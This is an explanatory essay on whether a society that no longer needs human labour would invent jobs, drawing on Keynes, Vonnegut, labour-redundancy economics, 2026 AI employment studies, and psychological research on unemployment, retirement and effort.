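# Simulated scarcity and artificial work: could a society that no longer needs labour invent jobs to satisfy a need for employment?

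## The scenario and where it comes from

Artificial work is job-like activity that people create or keep going even though nobody needs its product or machines could supply it more cheaply. Simulated scarcity is the related practice of deliberately creating or preserving a need so that people have something to do. Both terms belong to a scenario in which machines produce enough for everyone, but people still have jobs because they seem to need what a job gives them besides the wage.

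In this scenario, set in a town some decades from now, automated farms and factories fill the shops, software keeps the accounts, and every household receives an income that covers its needs whether or not anyone in it works. The morning buses are still full of people going to work. One passenger spends the day checking permits that a program has already checked. Another mends kerbs in a gang of twelve, though one machine could finish the job by lunch. The town employs them because its voters believe that people break down without jobs.

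Many people already hold that belief. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who live without ordinary employment, cites a recent US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The futures it considers include material abundance in which work is available but unnecessary, and state programmes that guarantee or provide jobs. In the review, these futures can occur together, and the town above combines the two.

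### Keynes and Vonnegut

The best-known early version of the problem is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Writing during the slump, Keynes argued that it hid a longer trend. He expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, which takes growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1% a year. He thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacture might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He warned of "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. But he regarded this as a temporary problem of adjustment on the way to solving "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence.

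Keynes's argument that this problem can be solved depends on dividing human needs into two kinds. Absolute needs are those we feel whatever other people have, and relative needs are those we feel only because meeting them lifts us above other people. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living, but he thought absolute needs have a ceiling that we might reach sooner than we expect. A reader who thinks rich people mostly want rank will doubt the conclusion, because no amount of output can put everyone above everyone else.

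Keynes did not think that solving the economic problem would make people happy, at least at first. He thought evolution had fitted human beings, with all their "impulses and deepest instincts", for the struggle to subsist, so success would take away their traditional purpose. He asked whether we should expect a general "nervous breakdown". His evidence came from the people around him. The wives of well-off men had lost their household tasks and found nothing to replace them. The rich in general, whom he called an "advance guard" for everyone else, had mostly failed to live well with their leisure. These were one man's observations of his own class, and he expected people to do better with practice. But the worry is serious and does not depend on his examples.

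Keynes proposed sharing out what work remained. He thought that "for many ages to come" the old Adam in us would be so strong that "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented". People would therefore do more small jobs for themselves and "spread the bread thin on the butter". He deliberately inverted the usual phrase because, in his future, butter is plentiful and work is scarce. He thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people.

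Keynes proposed to ration real work rather than invent more. He claimed only that the short week might put the problem off "for a great while", and he left open what should happen once the necessary work came to less than three hours a day each. A society that reaches that point and still believes that people need some work to be content has to make up the missing hours. It can invent jobs, or people can set themselves goals for the sake of having some, an option the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores in *Deep Utopia*.

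Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, separates two predictions in the essay, fast productivity growth and a fifteen-hour week. The fifteen-hour week has not arrived. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. The anthropologist David Graeber argued instead that the economy filled the freed hours with jobs that the people doing them consider pointless.

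Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), is an early picture of a society that invents jobs. Vonnegut had worked in publicity at General Electric, where managers told him to keep quiet about new automatic machines in case the union used them to frighten its members. Some of the company's engineers also had private misgivings, and Vonnegut later recalled that their unease gave him the idea for the book, according to Portside. He set it in the fictional city of Ilium after a third world war. Manager-engineers live on one side of the river, and people whose jobs have gone to machines live on the other. Those who cannot compete with the machines and have no other income can join either the Army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, nicknamed "Reeks and Wrecks", according to Mal Warwick on Books.

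The Corps repairs roads and bridges, and Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* likens it to the WPA, the American relief-work agency of the 1930s. The roads do need mending, but the headcount is artificial, since the government assigns far more people than the job takes to keep them busy. According to EBSCO's summary, *Player Piano by Kurt Vonnegut*, the displaced citizens are fed and housed but still feel that their lives are meaningless. A novel is not evidence that this would happen, but it does state a position opposed to that of the town's voters, namely that people can tell when nobody needs their work, and that such a job does not give them what they lost.

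### Four ways a job can be unneeded

Calling a job "unneeded" can mean at least four things, and arguments about artificial work often go wrong by sliding between them.

1. The product is worthless. An official compiles a monthly report that no one opens.
2. The product is useful but a machine could make it for less. The road gangs in *Player Piano* come closest to this.
3. Someone created the need on purpose. For decades New Jersey barred drivers from pumping their own petrol, so every filling station had to hire attendants.
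4. The product is valuable only because a human being made it. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of people whom we might go on employing even if machines did the same work better. They call these nostalgic jobs.

One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the job disappeared. If the official stops writing the report, only the official notices. If a machine replaces the road gang, the road still gets mended and the taxpayer saves money. If New Jersey repeals its rule, drivers fill their own tanks and no longer need attendants. But if a machine replaces the priest, the congregation loses something it wanted.

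For that reason "artificial work" covers the unread report, the oversized road gang and the petrol attendant, but does not comfortably cover the priest. A customer who wants a human priest wants something no machine can supply, so the job meets a real demand, though perhaps a fragile one. "Make-work" is a narrower term for artificial work that someone, usually a government, sets up on purpose to give people employment, as Vonnegut's government does with the Corps. The unread report is usually not make-work, because nobody planned it. "Simulated scarcity" refers to the need, not the job. The New Jersey rule may be a case of it, but only if legislators wanted to protect the attendants' jobs. If they were worried about fires, it was an ordinary safety rule that created jobs as a side effect. The definition therefore depends on motive, which is often hard to establish.

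A "pointless job" is one whose holder believes it serves no purpose, which is what Graeber meant by a "bullshit job". The holder can be wrong in either direction. A clerk may think a report useless when an auditor depends on it, and a road worker may be proud of the job without knowing that a machine could do it for a tenth of the cost.

### When labour no longer earns its keep

These jobs can exist while human labour in general still has value. Office workers can write reports that nobody reads while plumbers earn more than ever. The extreme version of the scenario requires human labour in general to have lost its value. Economists call labour economically redundant when the wage a person could earn in competition with machines is below the cost of keeping that person alive.

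Korinek and Juelfs explain how this could happen. The cost of having a machine do a task sets a ceiling on what an employer will pay a person to do it. As machines get cheaper, the ceiling falls and workers move to tasks that machines do badly, as they have done for centuries. If machines come to do everything, no such tasks remain, and the ceiling can fall below subsistence. Suppose that replacing human labour in its most expensive use costs a billion dollars at first, that keeping the human alive costs a thousand, and that the price of the machines halves every two years. After twenty halvings, or about forty years, the machines cost less than keeping the human alive. The result depends heavily on the steady halving, which has roughly held for computer chips but may not hold for robots or electricity.

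They distinguish a strong form of redundancy from a weak one. In the strong form, machines can do every valuable task for less than a human needs to live on. In the weak form, some tasks still need people, but too few to keep wages up. They illustrate the weak form with an economy in which one worker has to press the "on" switch every morning. Human labour is indispensable in that economy, but the market wage may still be too low to live on, because everyone is competing for a job that only one person needs to do.

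Korinek and Juelfs argue that two common replies miss the point. One is that automation has always created new jobs, and that it is a fallacy to suppose there is a fixed amount of work. They agree about the fallacy, but by redundancy they mean that jobs do not pay a living wage, even if jobs still exist. The other reply comes from trade theory, which holds that a country that is worse at making everything still gains by specialising in what it is least bad at, its comparative advantage. That theory takes the country's workers as given, whether or not they earn enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared human workers to farm horses after the tractor arrived. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some tasks, but their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

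If labour became redundant, people would need another source of income, such as a share in the machines' earnings or a public payment. An artificial job would then be a way of paying people that income on condition that they attend.

### Automation and jobs in late 2026

No country is near this point, although the technology is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents (programs that carry out a whole task by themselves) on 240 real freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the top score rose from 2.5% to about 16% in some eight months. Anthropic's Fable 5, which reached that score, already has stronger successors. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a very high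 score would not show that machines could take over whole occupations, because the projects are well defined and self-contained and most jobs are not. Businesses use the technology widely, but so far with modest effect. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a survey of French firms with at least twenty employees, in which 67% used generative AI in the spring of 2026 and 31% of those users had seen productivity gains.

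Total employment has barely responded to AI. US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, although employers unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The most detailed American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and finds no widespread displacement. Employment in its sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

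Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% over that period in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group 19% below where it would be had it kept pace. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring less, and very little from layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect than their payroll sample does. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. AI is therefore a likely contributor, though nobody yet knows how much it contributes.

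France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

Other American findings are mixed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people who lose a job there take longer to find another. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both can be true, since higher unemployment in some occupations may not show up across all graduates.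 *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, again mostly because of reduced hiring.

Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace more workers after 2027, and one of them estimates the eventual total at up to 9% of the workforce (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). That would be a serious disruption, but it would still leave most people in jobs that somebody needs done.

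The low layoff figures may mean that AI cannot yet do the jobs, or, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks, that the jobs are turning into checking and supervising what AI produces. The political writer Richard Hanania suggests a third possibility, that managers keep people whose reports and spreadsheets AI could already produce. Lichtenberg quotes some of his reasons: managers like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and do not want to feel like the bad guy for cutting jobs. If Hanania is right, some artificial work already exists in ordinary offices without any government having planned it. His list is conjecture, with no count of such jobs to support it, and payroll records would not reveal them because they do not show whether anyone needed the work.

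## Do people have an evolved need for jobs?

If Hanania is right, managers keep unneeded staff for their own reasons. The voters in the imagined town send people to work for the workers' own sake, because they believe that people break down without jobs. Keynes partly agreed with them, and thought evolution was responsible. If people did evolve a need for jobs, it should work like hunger. People who lived before there were employers should have felt the lack of a job, and people without jobs should suffer whatever their neighbours call their situation.

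Wanting to exert oneself is different from wanting to be employed. Much of the evidence cited for an inborn need to work concerns only exertion, and a fair amount of it comes from studies of rats.

### Working for food that is free

In 1963 the psychologist G. D. Jensen trained 200 rats to press a bar for food, one pellet a press, then put a dish of 250 free pellets in the box. According to Mishima's *A review of researches on animal's "work"* (2016), 44% of the rats still got more than half of their food by pressing the bar. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading, which means working for something that is also available for free. Small children do it too. In a 1970 experiment, five- and six-year-olds could get marbles by pressing a lever or by sitting in a chair in another part of the room, and they got 63% of their marbles from the lever.

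Jensen thought that pressing the bar had an appeal of its own. In *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon* (1972), Taylor pointed out that Jensen's rats came to prefer the bar only after more than 640 training presses, and then had only one day to choose. Taylor gave 25 rats a thousand training presses and fifteen days to choose. Only three preferred to work, and the group took more of its food from the dish as the days passed. Taylor then repeated the experiment with water and 25 thirsty rats. None preferred the bar, and by the end they were taking about 95% of their water free.

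Researchers have since offered many other species a choice between free food and food they must work for. Most animals will do some work while free food remains, but fewer prefer working. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* (Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere, 2024) tabulates earlier results, which show a preference for working in starlings and jungle fowl and conflicting results in rats, pigs and domestic chickens. The 38 pet dogs in that study nosed kibble out of a fabric mat while an open tray still held food, but they did not favour the mat. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021), 17 cats could eat from a tray or a food puzzle, and none ate more from the puzzle.

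Animals that work for food when they could have it free seem to want something other than the work. The amount of effort matters a good deal. In one experiment that Mishima describes, rats preferred to earn their food when a pellet took one or two presses, but switched to the free food when it took ten. Most studies also find that hungrier animals are less inclined to work for food they could have free. In another experiment, pigeons pecked a key that delivered grain along with a click and a change in the lighting. When the researchers moved the click and the lighting change to the free dish, the pigeons almost stopped pecking the key. They apparently liked making something happen. Other researchers think that animals are gathering information about where they might find food if the easy supply fails. That would fit a remark in *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* that nobody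 has reported the behaviour in wild animals, as opposed to captive or domestic ones, which have plenty to eat and little to find out.

A well-fed animal in a cage will often do a little easy work. If people are like that, we should expect the residents of the automated town to grow tomatoes, but we have no reason to expect them to want to check permits forty hours a week.

### Idleness and effort in people

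Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang looked for a similar inclination in people in *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (2010). In their experiment, 98 students filled in a questionnaire and then had to wait fifteen minutes for the next one. They could hand in the first one just outside the room and sit, or take it to a place that was a fifteen-minute round trip away on foot. Both places gave out a chocolate. When the chocolates were the same, 32% of the students walked. When one place had milk chocolate and the other had dark, 59% walked, although the researchers had chosen two kinds that people liked equally and had varied which place had which. Afterwards, the students who walked reported feeling happier than those who sat.

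Those students had chosen the walk themselves, so cheerful people may have been more likely to walk. In a second experiment the researchers therefore told each student which place to use, and those they sent on the walk were again happier. A different group, who only heard the set-up described, mostly predicted this. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013), Hsee concludes that people know idleness may make them unhappy but stay idle anyway unless they have a reason to move. Almost any reason is enough. In a variant that Jarrett (2010) describes in *We're happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness*, students could pass the time by taking a bracelet apart and rebuilding it. Most sat idle if they could only rebuild the original design, but they tended to take up the task if they could make a second, equally attractive one.

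Hsee and colleagues suggested that governments might make idle citizens happier by having them "build bridges that are actually useless". But the students in their experiment had put their belongings aside beforehand, so those who did not walk had nothing to do for fifteen minutes. An unemployed adult has years to fill, but also a phone, a kitchen, and perhaps children and friends. The experiments show that people dislike waiting with nothing to do and will use even a weak excuse to avoid it. They do not compare a pointless job with free time that people can spend as they like, which is the comparison needed to decide whether to invent jobs.

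A second line of research examines how effort affects the value of an activity. People and other animals usually avoid effort, yet people also value it and seek it out, which the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and colleagues call the "effort paradox" (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, *Effort paradox redux*). In the first of five studies in *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025), participants rated their more effortful activities as more meaningful but less enjoyable. The effect does not seem to depend on the activity having a purpose. Inzlicht's *why we love hard work* describes experiments in which people added either zero or three to each digit of a number, and those who added three found the exercise more meaningful.

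Other psychologists doubt that people want effort. Erik Bijleveld, who worked on a review of studies that found mental effort unpleasant, suggests that people may choose demanding activities "despite the effort, not because of it", as Baisas reports in *Study confirms that thinking hard is unpleasant*. A chess player, for example, may want to play the game and put up with the thinking. Experiments that let people choose between an easy and a hard task have had mixed results. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easy task, and those who sometimes chose the hard one did so more often when the reward was larger. But in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept sorting numbers when it earned them nothing extra. Participants said that the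 task was interesting, that they did not want to sit waiting for the next round, or that they wanted to stay in practice.

People therefore probably have some taste for exertion, which is stronger in some than in others and coexists with a general wish to avoid effort. None of these experiments involved a job. Campbell and colleagues were studying leisure, and asked whether hard hobbies could supply some of the purpose people now get from work.

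### People who lived without employers

The human species is about 300,000 years old and lived by hunting and gathering for about 95% of that time, according to The Nation's *Making a Living*, a review of the anthropologist James Suzman's book *Work*. Until the 1960s, most scholars thought hunter-gatherers had to work constantly to survive. At a 1966 conference, the anthropologist Richard Lee reported that the !Kung of southern Africa got their food with "a modest effort" and had more free time than people in rich industrial countries. Marshall Sahlins made a similar case, and Suzman puts the forager's working week at about fifteen hours, the same figure Keynes predicted for the future.

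Critics think the figure is too low because it covers getting food but leaves out much of the cooking, toolmaking and housework. Including those brings the total much closer to a modern working week. The Nation's reviewer grants that Lee and Sahlins may have underestimated the hours, but thinks they were largely right that foragers did not live on the edge of starvation, and cites chemical analyses of ancient bones in support.

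This dispute matters less here than it does to the question of whether our ancestors had an easy life, because even if the highest estimate is right, nobody employed them. A woman who spends an afternoon cracking nuts for her family is working, but she has no employer and so no job to lose. Wage employment has been normal for adults for only a few centuries, and only in some places. That is too short a time for natural selection to have produced a desire for it.

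A defender of the voters could reply that people might have evolved to want to be useful to a group, and that a job may now be the usual way to satisfy that want. Chocolate cake similarly satisfies an evolved desire for sugar and fat. This is a good reply, but it replaces the claim that people need jobs with the claim that they need something jobs provide, which other arrangements might provide too.

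Suzman's evolutionary account resembles one of Hsee's. Hsee says that people have "excessive energy" and want to avoid idleness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Make One Happy, Make One Busy*. Suzman goes further and argues that all living things work off surplus energy, peacocks by growing tails and humans by making work for themselves. The reviewer answers that people with surplus energy could organise their lives around parties. If the same law accounts for peacocks' tails, the first cities and pointless office jobs, it also cannot explain why a society with surplus energy would choose office jobs.

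People outside foraging societies have also centred their lives on things other than jobs. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* starts with the courtiers of Louis XIV, who did not work for pay and saw no meaning in work. The duke of Saint-Simon spent much of his life in disputes over which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and who could wear which hat in front of a duke. The working-class Italian Americans of Boston's West End, whom the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among in 1957 and 1958, had jobs, usually unskilled and insecure ones. They worked just enough to pay for a life that revolved around evenings with relatives and childhood friends, and although they liked to show off, they never did so about their jobs.

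Collier concludes that people need a recognised place among others and the respect of their peers to live meaningful lives, but do not need work or anything like it. However, she does not find the alternatives to work attractive. Where a person's standing comes from belonging to a group, members spend their time policing one another, and West End boys who did well at school could expect to be bullied for it. In her view, modern work has the great merit of letting people earn respect for what they do instead of who they know.

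Her cases are few and chosen to make a point, and the West Enders who wanted careers had moved out before Gans arrived. She also reports contrary evidence from the life stories of thousands of mostly elderly people, which the American government paid writers to record in the late 1930s. A 2025 analysis found that work featured in them as prominently as family and community. But her examples show that a whole community can treat jobs as unimportant without serious harm to its members, which should not happen if the need for a job were like hunger.

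### What the unemployed lose

People who lose a job today often struggle to cope, and psychologists have argued for decades about why. The argument goes back to a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone depended on one textile factory. After the factory closed, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and a group of colleagues went there in the early 1930s to see how the villagers lived. The villagers did less than before, although they had more free time. They borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of clubs, and many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day.

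Jahoda later turned this into a theory. In her terms, a job's manifest function, or intended purpose, is to provide an income. A job also has five latent functions, or unintended benefits. It divides up the day, brings people into contact with others, involves them in a purpose larger than their own, gives them status and an identity, and keeps them active. She argued that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits.

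The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with Marie Jahoda about the cause. He argued that unemployment does harm mainly through lost income, because people who are short of money cannot plan, have few choices and lose control over the future. The evidence from Marienthal cannot show who was right, because people there lost their wages and their work at the same time. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give some people money and others the same money for doing a job, as economists have since done in Rohingya refugee camps.

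Creed and Macintyre compared the two theories in a survey of unemployed Australians, which Chan and colleagues summarise. Financial strain was the best predictor of psychological wellbeing, as Fryer would expect. Three of Jahoda's five functions (status, time structure and collective purpose) also helped to predict it, while social contact and regular activity did not. The survey measured people only once, so distress may make their days less structured rather than the reverse. Still, both theories seem partly right, and Fryer's seems to explain more.

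Chan and colleagues cite European studies in which unemployed people see friends and family as often as other people do, and sometimes more often. When they do withdraw, it is mostly from clubs and outings that cost money. They also tend to mix with other jobless people, possibly to avoid feeling judged.

### Four ways of not needing to work

Unemployed people are only one of the groups that live without jobs, and they fare the worst. Plant closures provide the best evidence that unemployment itself does the harm, since they put healthy and unhealthy workers alike out of work. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues cite, people who lost their jobs this way were 79% more likely to die that year, and 11% more likely twenty years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty alone probably does not explain this. But money still matters. Another study found that plant closures raised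 depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones.

Unemployed people report much lower satisfaction with their lives than people with jobs, but in some studies their mood from hour to hour is about as good. They find many of their activities less pleasant than employed people do, but they also have more time for leisure, which most people enjoy more than work. The harm therefore shows up mainly when they judge how their life is going, which suggests that other people's standards play a part.

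In several American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners went on working, which might suggest that people need jobs. The Swedish prizes averaged a little under $400,000 in today's money, not enough to support a young person for life. But in one of the American studies the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were most likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or they already had rewarding jobs. Many of the Swedish winners took weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours.

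The lottery results show that most people with money still want some work, at least in a society where their friends have jobs. They do not show that any job would satisfy this want. The winners who kept working had real jobs, could now leave whenever they liked, and earned wages on top of the prize. People in the town's artificial jobs might earn a wage, but they would have none of the other advantages.

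Retired people provide the strongest evidence against the voters. Over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing changed little for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and steadily improved for about 5%, often because they had left stressful work. No group's wellbeing fell permanently, but the study included only people who lived at least eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who did badly.

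But between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that an employer, an illness or a relative's need for care forced them out. They do much worse than those who chose to retire, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. Stay-at-home mothers show the same pattern. In one study, those who wanted a job adjusted worst, and they did worse than mothers who worked only for the money and would have preferred to be at home. Whether people chose their situation seems to matter more than whether they have a job.

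Retirement slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, although people who leave low-status or exhausting jobs often feel more purpose afterwards. It also appears to speed up mental decline. Researchers compared people who retired earlier and later because of differences in countries' pension rules, rather than their health, and found that early retirement weakens memory and thinking. The brain probably needs exercise, and many people get some of it at work.

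People seem to need little activity to make up for the other losses. Older people who volunteer tend to have greater life satisfaction, more purpose and better health, and the benefits appear at about one hour a week and grow little beyond two. Happy and healthy people are more likely to volunteer, so volunteering probably doesn't cause all of the difference. But if it causes even part of it, people could get the latent functions of work in far fewer hours than a full-time job takes, and Keynes's fifteen hours a week would be plenty.

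### Why reaching pension age helps

One finding in the review separates the effect of a person's circumstances from the effect of being called unemployed or retired. German researchers followed unemployed people as they reached pension age. Their income and daily activities changed little, and they still had no job, yet their life satisfaction rose significantly. A study across several European countries found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the age of early retirement, again without a significant rise in state payments or social activity.

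Jahoda's theory as a whole cannot explain this, since retiring gives an unemployed person's day no more structure or company. Only the parts of the theory about status and identity could explain it. Most people believe that a healthy adult of working age ought to have a job, so an unemployed person breaks a rule that no longer applies after retirement, which people regard as earned. On this explanation, the person was ashamed of being unemployed, and reaching retirement age removed the reason for shame.

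Retirement may also help because it ends the applications and rejections, and because a pension may be less worrying than a benefit that an official can withdraw. That would support Fryer's view. In the United States, where losing a job can mean losing health insurance, money would probably matter more than it did in these European studies. But other evidence also suggests that the rule about work causes some of the harm. Across 29 studies, unemployment hurt people more in countries where that rule was stronger. In Britain, unemployed people suffered less if their partner, others in the household or many people in their region were also out of work, even though high regional unemployment makes a new job harder to find.

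If so, people need jobs partly because other people have them. If everyone lost their jobs at once, some of the need might disappear too, though a rule of this kind can outlast the conditions that produced it. The comparison with hunger fails here, because people do not stop being hungry when they turn 65 or when their neighbours have no food either.

### What workers say they would accept

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to measure how attached people are to their own jobs. It surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs sorted workers by the kind of job feature they rated most important. A third were "intrinsic" workers, who put purpose, learning or contributing to society first. Another 26% were "transactional" and cared most about pay and benefits, 23% put the community at work first,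 and 17% put status first.

The share of people who appear to work mainly for the money, only a quarter, depends partly on how Jacobs broke ties. Many people rate everything about a job as very important. About 2,000 of the 6,224 workers in the four groups had two or three motives tied for the top, and Jacobs placed them under whichever of those motives fewer workers rate that highly. People who gave both pay and another motive the highest possible score were always placed under the other motive.

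The more telling question asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to leave their jobs. It began at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of ten points to 120%, with health care and pensions protected throughout. Jacobs explains the answers with a simple model:

$$T^* = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}$$

Here *T\** is the smallest payment for which a person would leave their job, and *M* is their salary. *N_W* is the non-monetary value of the job to that person, *N_NW* is the non-monetary value of life without it, and *α* is how much the person values extra money. Someone who finds the two lives equally good apart from money will want exactly their salary, someone who would miss the job will want more, and someone who would rather be elsewhere will accept less.

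By this measure, most workers would rather not be in their jobs. A slight majority said they would leave in exchange for 80% of their salary or less, and about three quarters would leave for their full salary. In the model, this means that the job makes the rest of these workers' lives worse, and the pay compensates them for it.

But 20% of the workers would not leave even for 120%. This share was similar among low, middle and high earners. It was 29% in India, where the online survey mostly reached educated city-dwellers, and 16% to 18% in the other three countries. Intrinsic workers wanted the most money to leave and status-driven workers the least, apparently because many status-driven workers wanted to do something more ambitious. Over half of them said they would start a business, look for another job or do something similar. Most intrinsic workers said they would volunteer or care for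 others, and 79% of transactional workers said they would rest or travel.

These are stated preferences about a hypothetical payment, and people are not always good at predicting what they would do. Some who refused may have expected a pay rise, or doubted that any government would keep paying, while others who accepted might have gone back to work within a year. Three quarters say they would leave, whereas 85% or more of lottery winners stay. This may be partly because people talk about quitting and do not do it, but the two choices also differ. A lottery winner who keeps the job gets both the prize and the wages, while a worker in the survey had to give up the job to get the payment.

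### The needs that jobs meet

The evidence supports several needs, some more strongly than others. People need a reliable income and enough control over their lives to make plans, and they suffer when plant closures or forced retirement take these away. They also need a social position that others respect, which is the most likely reason unemployed people feel better when they become pensioners. Reasonable evidence suggests that they need mental exercise and some structure and purpose in the week, though a few hours may be enough for the latter. The evidence that they need a workplace for company is weak. Many people also like some effort, as long as it isn't too demanding.

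Some group of people meets each of these needs without a job. Pensioners have secure incomes and a respected position, volunteers have purpose, and the West Enders had more company than most office workers. The evidence doesn't require an evolved drive for employment itself, and anyone proposing one would have to explain why foragers managed without employers, why most people who choose to retire are content, and why most workers say they would leave for a good enough guarantee.

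The voters are partly right. A job is unusual in supplying nearly all these things at once, and in most rich countries it is the only arrangement that does so for adults under 65. Closing the offices and sending everyone a cheque would leave many people worse off, at least for a while, in ways the money would not fix. An artificial job could supply income and structure quite easily. Respect would be harder to supply because it depends on what other people think of the job, and the permit-checker's neighbours may know that a program has already checked the permits.

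## When is work that produces nothing worth doing? An economic model

A town with enough of everything could afford to employ the permit-checker, who might benefit from the job. Korinek and Juelfs model when people should keep working once machines produce plenty. They imagine a planner who designs society's institutions from scratch to maximize everyone's total welfare. In their model, a job can be worth doing even when its product is worth nothing, but that alone does not justify paying someone to do it.

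### One person

Start with a person who can work any fraction *ℓ* of her time, from none (*ℓ* = 0) to as much as a human being can manage (*ℓ* = 1). Working flat out she would produce goods worth *w*, her productivity. She also has an income *T* that does not depend on her work, such as a dividend or a pension. Her consumption *c* is therefore *wℓ* + *T*. She needs a minimum, *c*₀, to stay alive, and above that minimum her welfare is

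$$U = u(c - c_0) + v(1 - \ell)$$

Here *u* is the value she gets from consumption beyond subsistence and *v* is the value she gets from leisure. Each extra unit of either adds value, but less than the one before. A prime marks the value of a little more, so *u*′ is what one extra unit of consumption is worth to her, and *v*′(1) is what she loses by giving up the first moment of a completely free week.

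Her situation falls into one of three regions.

1. **Perish.** If *T* + *w* is less than *c*₀, she could not feed herself even by working all the time.
2. **Work.** If she can survive and her productivity is high enough, she works. When *T* is below *c*₀ she has to, and when it is above *c*₀ she does so for the extra goods.
3. **Do not work.** If *T* is above *c*₀ and her productivity is low, the goods she could make are not worth the leisure she would lose.

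For someone who can live on *T*, the border between the last two regions is a reservation productivity:

$$\bar{w}(T) = \frac{v'(1)}{u'(T - c_0)}$$

The numerator is the utility lost in the first moment of work, and the denominator is the utility gained from the first extra goods. As *T* rises, extra goods add less utility, so the border rises. If *u* = ln(*c* − *c*₀) and *v* = ln(1 − *ℓ*), the border is *T* − *c*₀. Someone with 10 units more than she needs to survive should work only if spending all her time working would produce more than 10 units.

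Automation tends to lower *w*, and it raises *T* for anyone who owns some of the machines or gets a share of their earnings. She gains if the rise in *T* outweighs the fall in *w*. If *T* stays the same, she moves towards the first region. Korinek and Juelfs note that the median American family's wealth would replace only about two years of its income.

The economist Ben Charoenwong's *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"* raises two objections to this set-up. The first is that the model treats *T* as given, although in reality it depends on who owns the robots. The second is that people stop work altogether only because Korinek and Juelfs dropped the standard assumption that the first moment of work carries no disutility. They dropped it deliberately, because it implies that everyone works a little for even the smallest wage. Their version is more plausible for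 someone with friends and a garden than for the students whom Hsee and colleagues left in a room for fifteen minutes with nothing to do, some of whom might have paid to leave.

### Who should stop first

Now suppose there are many people with different productivities. Total output depends on the machines and on everyone's labour, and an hour of work from a more productive person adds more. A planner who weights everyone's welfare equally would give everyone the same consumption and ask only those above a productivity threshold to work.

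With the logarithms above, and assuming that an extra unit of labour adds one unit of output, a person's share of time at work is 1 − (*c* − *c*₀)/*w*. If everyone consumes 10 above subsistence, a person with productivity 40 works three quarters of the time, a person with productivity 20 works half the time, and a person with productivity 10 does not work. If consumption above subsistence rises to 20, the person with productivity 40 works half the time and the person with productivity 20 stops working. Once machines alone produce enough to raise everyone's consumption above subsistence to the level of the highest productivity, nobody works.

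The least productive workers stop first because their work adds the least and they enjoy leisure as much as anyone. Vonnegut's government does the reverse when it sends displaced workers to mend roads. For the same reason, Korinek and Juelfs criticise welfare systems that force people with low productivity to work.

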